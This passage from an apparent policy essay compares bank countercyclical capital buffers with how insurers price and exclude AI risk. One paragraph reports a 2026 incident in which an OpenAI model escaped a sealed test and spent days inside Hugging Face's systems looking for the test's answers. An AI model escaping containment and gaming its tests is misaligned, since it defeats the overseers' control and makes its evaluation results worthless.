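One remedy is to base the weight on an average over many years. If the bank in the example averaged nine years of defaults at 1% and one at 2%, its estimate would rise only to 1.1%, and the requirement would rise to €7.64 per €100. Its €740 million could then support about €9.7 billion of loans instead of €8.1 billion. Basel II already asked banks for default probabilities averaged over good and bad years, but the German charges still rose by half a percentage point, so the banks' estimates evidently still moved with the cycle.

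The other main remedy leaves the risk weights alone and varies the total capital requirement. Basel III introduced a countercyclical buffer, an extra requirement that national authorities raise when credit is growing too fast and release in a downturn. The standard range is 0 to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 2% buffer would build up an extra €2 billion of capital in good years, which the regulator would let it use in a downturn.

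Behn and colleagues doubted that the buffer would have helped in 2008, because a regulator can't raise it in advance of a shock that nobody expects. Many regulators have since reached a similar view and now aim to keep some buffer in place in normal times. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted this approach or were doing so, with rates from 0.5% to 2%. The Bank of England released its buffer after two shocks it could not have anticipated, the vote to leave the EU and the arrival of Covid-19. But it estimated that the UK would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 for banks to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. That is well above the rates regulators now keep in normal times.

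The releases in 2020 seem to have worked. The Basel Committee (2022) found further evidence that temporary cuts in capital requirements supported lending during the pandemic. Dursun-de Neef and colleagues, in *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply* (2023), found that the release left the average European bank's lending about 5.6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. But they also found that banks with higher buffers had cut lending more at the start of the pandemic, so part of the benefit came from undoing harm the buffers had caused. Governments were also supporting borrowers on a huge scale in 2020, and no crash like that of 2008 has tested the buffer yet.

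### When insurers withdraw

Insurers can cause a similar contraction by raising prices or refusing cover. After the attacks of September 2001, they stopped offering terrorism insurance, and Trout and colleagues report that this froze construction and grounded aviation. Lenders often won't finance an uninsured building. In 2002 Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares catastrophic terrorism losses, so that private insurers would return to the market.

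The insurers' withdrawal did a lot of economic damage but didn't cause more terrorist attacks, so the terrorism market is a better comparison for AI than bank lending. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

Cyber insurance had a milder cycle. Before 2020, US insurers typically paid out less than half of their cyber premiums in claims. The surge in ransomware pushed that share to about 70% in 2020. Many customers then saw their premiums double. If claims had stayed at the 2020 level, that increase would have cut the share to 35%, lower than before the surge. Insurers may have expected ransomware to keep growing, or they may have overreacted. By 2023, prices were falling again.

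CSIS, summarising Schwarcz and Wolff's research, describes cyber insurers competing on price and breadth of cover in the quiet years before the surge, while their security requirements stayed shallow. Premiums were too low for years, which made the later increase larger.

### Testing the premises on AI

The premise that losses hit many firms together is at least as plausible for AI as for banking, because many deployments depend on the same few providers. AI losses could also spread faster, since a faulty model update could reach thousands of firms within hours, while a recession develops over months.

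It is less clear that firms would use less AI if they lost their insurance. CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited, because customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption because of possible errors and malfunctions. But that result concerns the errors themselves, which might worry a firm just as much if it were insured. Company spending on frontier AI also grew by more than 300% in 2025, when insurers were already beginning to exclude it.

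The largest AI developers don't seem to depend on insurance either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover, which is small compared with the claims against it, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A small company that wants to sell an AI hiring tool to a bank is more likely to need a policy. Losing cover would therefore probably affect mostly small firms, not the developers whose models caused the loss.

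The premise that cutting back leads to more losses mostly doesn't hold for AI. Borrowers may become more likely to default when banks lend less, but the AI triage systems still in use don't become more dangerous when hospitals use them less after an accident, and they have fewer tasks on which to fail.

Using less AI can still do harm if the alternative is worse. If a frightening crash led a city to ban driverless taxis, and human drivers covered the 25 million miles the taxis would have driven, Waymo's record suggests there would be about two dozen extra injuries. But those injuries would appear in the records of human drivers, so they wouldn't raise the weight on driverless taxis and lead to another round of restrictions.

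A real spiral could develop in one case, if an insurer raises its price for everyone after an accident. Its safest customers may then leave, as Astra's users did in the earlier example, and the insurer has to raise its price again. The remedy is to distinguish better between deployments rather than to smooth the price over time.

### The quiet phase

For AI, the larger danger may be that weights fall too far when nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example, the clinical triage system had handled five million tasks without a claim, and its estimated rate was 0.80 claims per million. After another 45 million tasks without a claim, the estimate would fall to 0.29.

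That would be reasonable if the system were still doing the same job. But suppose the hospitals, reassured by the clean record, start letting it send some patients home without a nurse's check, and the average claim rises from $500,000 to $2 million. An insurer that still assumed $500,000 would charge for an expected loss of about $143,000 per million tasks when the true figure was at least $571,000. It would also be undercharging on many more tasks, because use of the system has grown.

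There are some signs of this already. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests some complacency. Trout and colleagues also think that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so the stakes of the tasks firms give them may rise faster than their dependability.

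Bank regulators' countercyclical buffer, which rises when credit grows rapidly, offers a partial solution. A regulator could similarly require insurers to set aside more when their clients' AI use grows quickly, or when clients give AI systems new powers, even if there have been no losses. Some of that growth would be harmless, and nobody knows yet how much should count as excessive. The exact threshold would matter less if the regulator started with a modest charge in normal times, as many bank regulators now do.

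Releasing a bank-style buffer is harder to justify for AI than building one up. Bank regulators release the buffer so that banks keep lending through a recession. After an AI accident, there is usually no comparable reason to make it cheaper to keep using the system. It would make more sense to let insurers draw on the money to pay claims and keep covering uses that the accident didn't affect.

### Exclusions

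An exclusion is the extreme case of a rising weight, because the insurer won't cover the use at any price. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Some are very broad, such as W. R. Berkley's proposal to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a claimant's lawyer could put a company's cover at risk just by mentioning AI in a complaint. Some exclusions may never take effect, since AIG, for example, obtained the right to use one but said it had no current plans to use it.

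CSIS argued in September 2026 that insurers had become the most important regulators of AI in the United States and were regulating it by withdrawing cover. With earlier technologies, insurers eventually offered cover to firms that met certain safety conditions, and those conditions became common practice. With AI, most insurers have so far taken only the first step of excluding the risk.

The insurers have understandable reasons. They wrote many of their existing policies before generative AI was common and never charged for the risk. They often can't see how a client uses AI. CSIS quotes a Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants, whose answers rested mostly on "views and opinions rather than data". Known losses range from a few hundred dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's settlement, so an average is of little use. The insurers also worry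 about accumulation risk.

These reasons mostly concern uncertainty about future losses. AI lawsuits were rising fast, but insurers began to withdraw before any AI disaster had drained their capital, so the exclusions don't fit the premise that weights rise after losses. Averaging past losses over more years wouldn't have prevented the exclusions, but better information or a limit on worst-case losses might. CSIS recommends a federal backstop like the one for nuclear power, in which each firm's own insurance pays first, then an industry-wide fund, and finally the government. Trout and colleagues sketch a version with about $500 million in the first layer and a fund in the low tens of billions. Making the industry pay before the government would leave firms with a reason to prevent losses, which the terrorism programme does poorly.

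It isn't clear how much the exclusions will slow the use of AI. CSIS predicts that adoption will "undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude AI from the next round of renewals. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the research, which recommends licensing independent verifiers. Leung and colleagues think insurers are covering some types of AI risk and excluding others, rather than simply retreating. Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but these usually pay at most $25–50 million per client. That may be plenty for a company with a customer-service chatbot, but not for a hospital chain that uses AI to triage thousands of patients a day.

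### How far should one incident move a weight?

Suppose the triage system in the example has its first claim. With the starting weight of 1.0 and a k of 20 million tasks, the estimate before the claim was 20 expected claims divided by 25 million tasks, or 0.80 per million. The claim raises it to 21/25, or 0.84, an increase of only 5%, however much press coverage the case gets. If the insurer had less confidence in its starting weight and set k at 4 million, the estimate would rise from 4/9 (0.44) to 5/9 (0.56), or by 25%.

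The small change is right if the claim is an ordinary mistake of a kind the starting weight already allowed for. At a rate of 0.80 per million, the insurer expected about four claims in five million tasks, so one claim is little evidence of higher risk.

A much larger change is justified if the claim reveals a new kind of failure. Suppose the provider updated the model last week, and the insurer had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that the update introduced a serious flaw, which would cause 10 claims per million tasks. An investigator then finds that the system misjudged a patient because of a common heart drug, and that it makes the same mistake with other patients who take the drug. Nearly every claim from such a flaw would follow this pattern, compared with 1 in 80 ordinary claims.

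With the flaw, claims are about 12.5 times as frequent, and each is 80 times as likely to follow the pattern, so a claim like this one is 1,000 times as likely if the flaw exists. The same single claim therefore raises the odds of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to about even, and raises the estimate to roughly (10 + 0.84)/2, or 5.4 claims per million tasks, nearly seven times the old estimate.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent almost four days in its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from a sealed test and was looking for the test's answers. CSIS reports that no customer data was touched, and an insurer that looked only at the financial loss would barely have changed its prices. The discovery that the attacker was an AI model mattered more for pricing than the size of the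 loss. Cyber insurers had assumed that sophisticated attacks were expensive to carry out, and an AI system that can attack without human help undermines that assumption for every client.

The larger response should also apply to fewer hospitals and end sooner. The drug flaw is a reason to raise the weight for every hospital that runs the updated model, but not for hospitals with a different one. Once the provider has fixed the flaw and testers have confirmed the fix on patients who take the drug, the insurer should remove most of the increase. Leaving the claim in a ten-year average instead would raise the weight too little while the flaw was dangerous and keep charging hospitals for it long afterwards.

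### Smoothing or speed

For ordinary claims, an insurer still has to choose how many years to average. Suppose a use normally produces four claims a year, and then a change in the model triples the true rate. The middle column shows the average estimate after one year at the higher rate, as a multiple of the old rate. The last column shows how far chance would typically move the estimate if the true rate had not changed.

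| Years in the average | Estimate one year after the rate triples | Typical error from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 16% |

A ten-year average would protect customers from sudden increases caused by bad luck, but it would miss most of a real tripling in risk. That may be a good trade-off for home loans, where the causes of default change slowly. But an AI system will probably have changed several times before a ten-year average fully reflects the higher risk.

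The best compromise is probably to treat claim counts and newly discovered flaws differently. An insurer could limit how much claim counts alone can move a weight in one year, say to 25% in either direction, but lift the limit when an investigation finds a flaw that testers can reproduce. It should also lift the limit when a firm replaces its model or gives it new powers, even if there has been no claim. Someone would have to judge which discoveries qualify, and after a widely publicised accident they would face pressure to accept whatever was found. Requiring testers to reproduce the flaw would make that pressure easier to resist.
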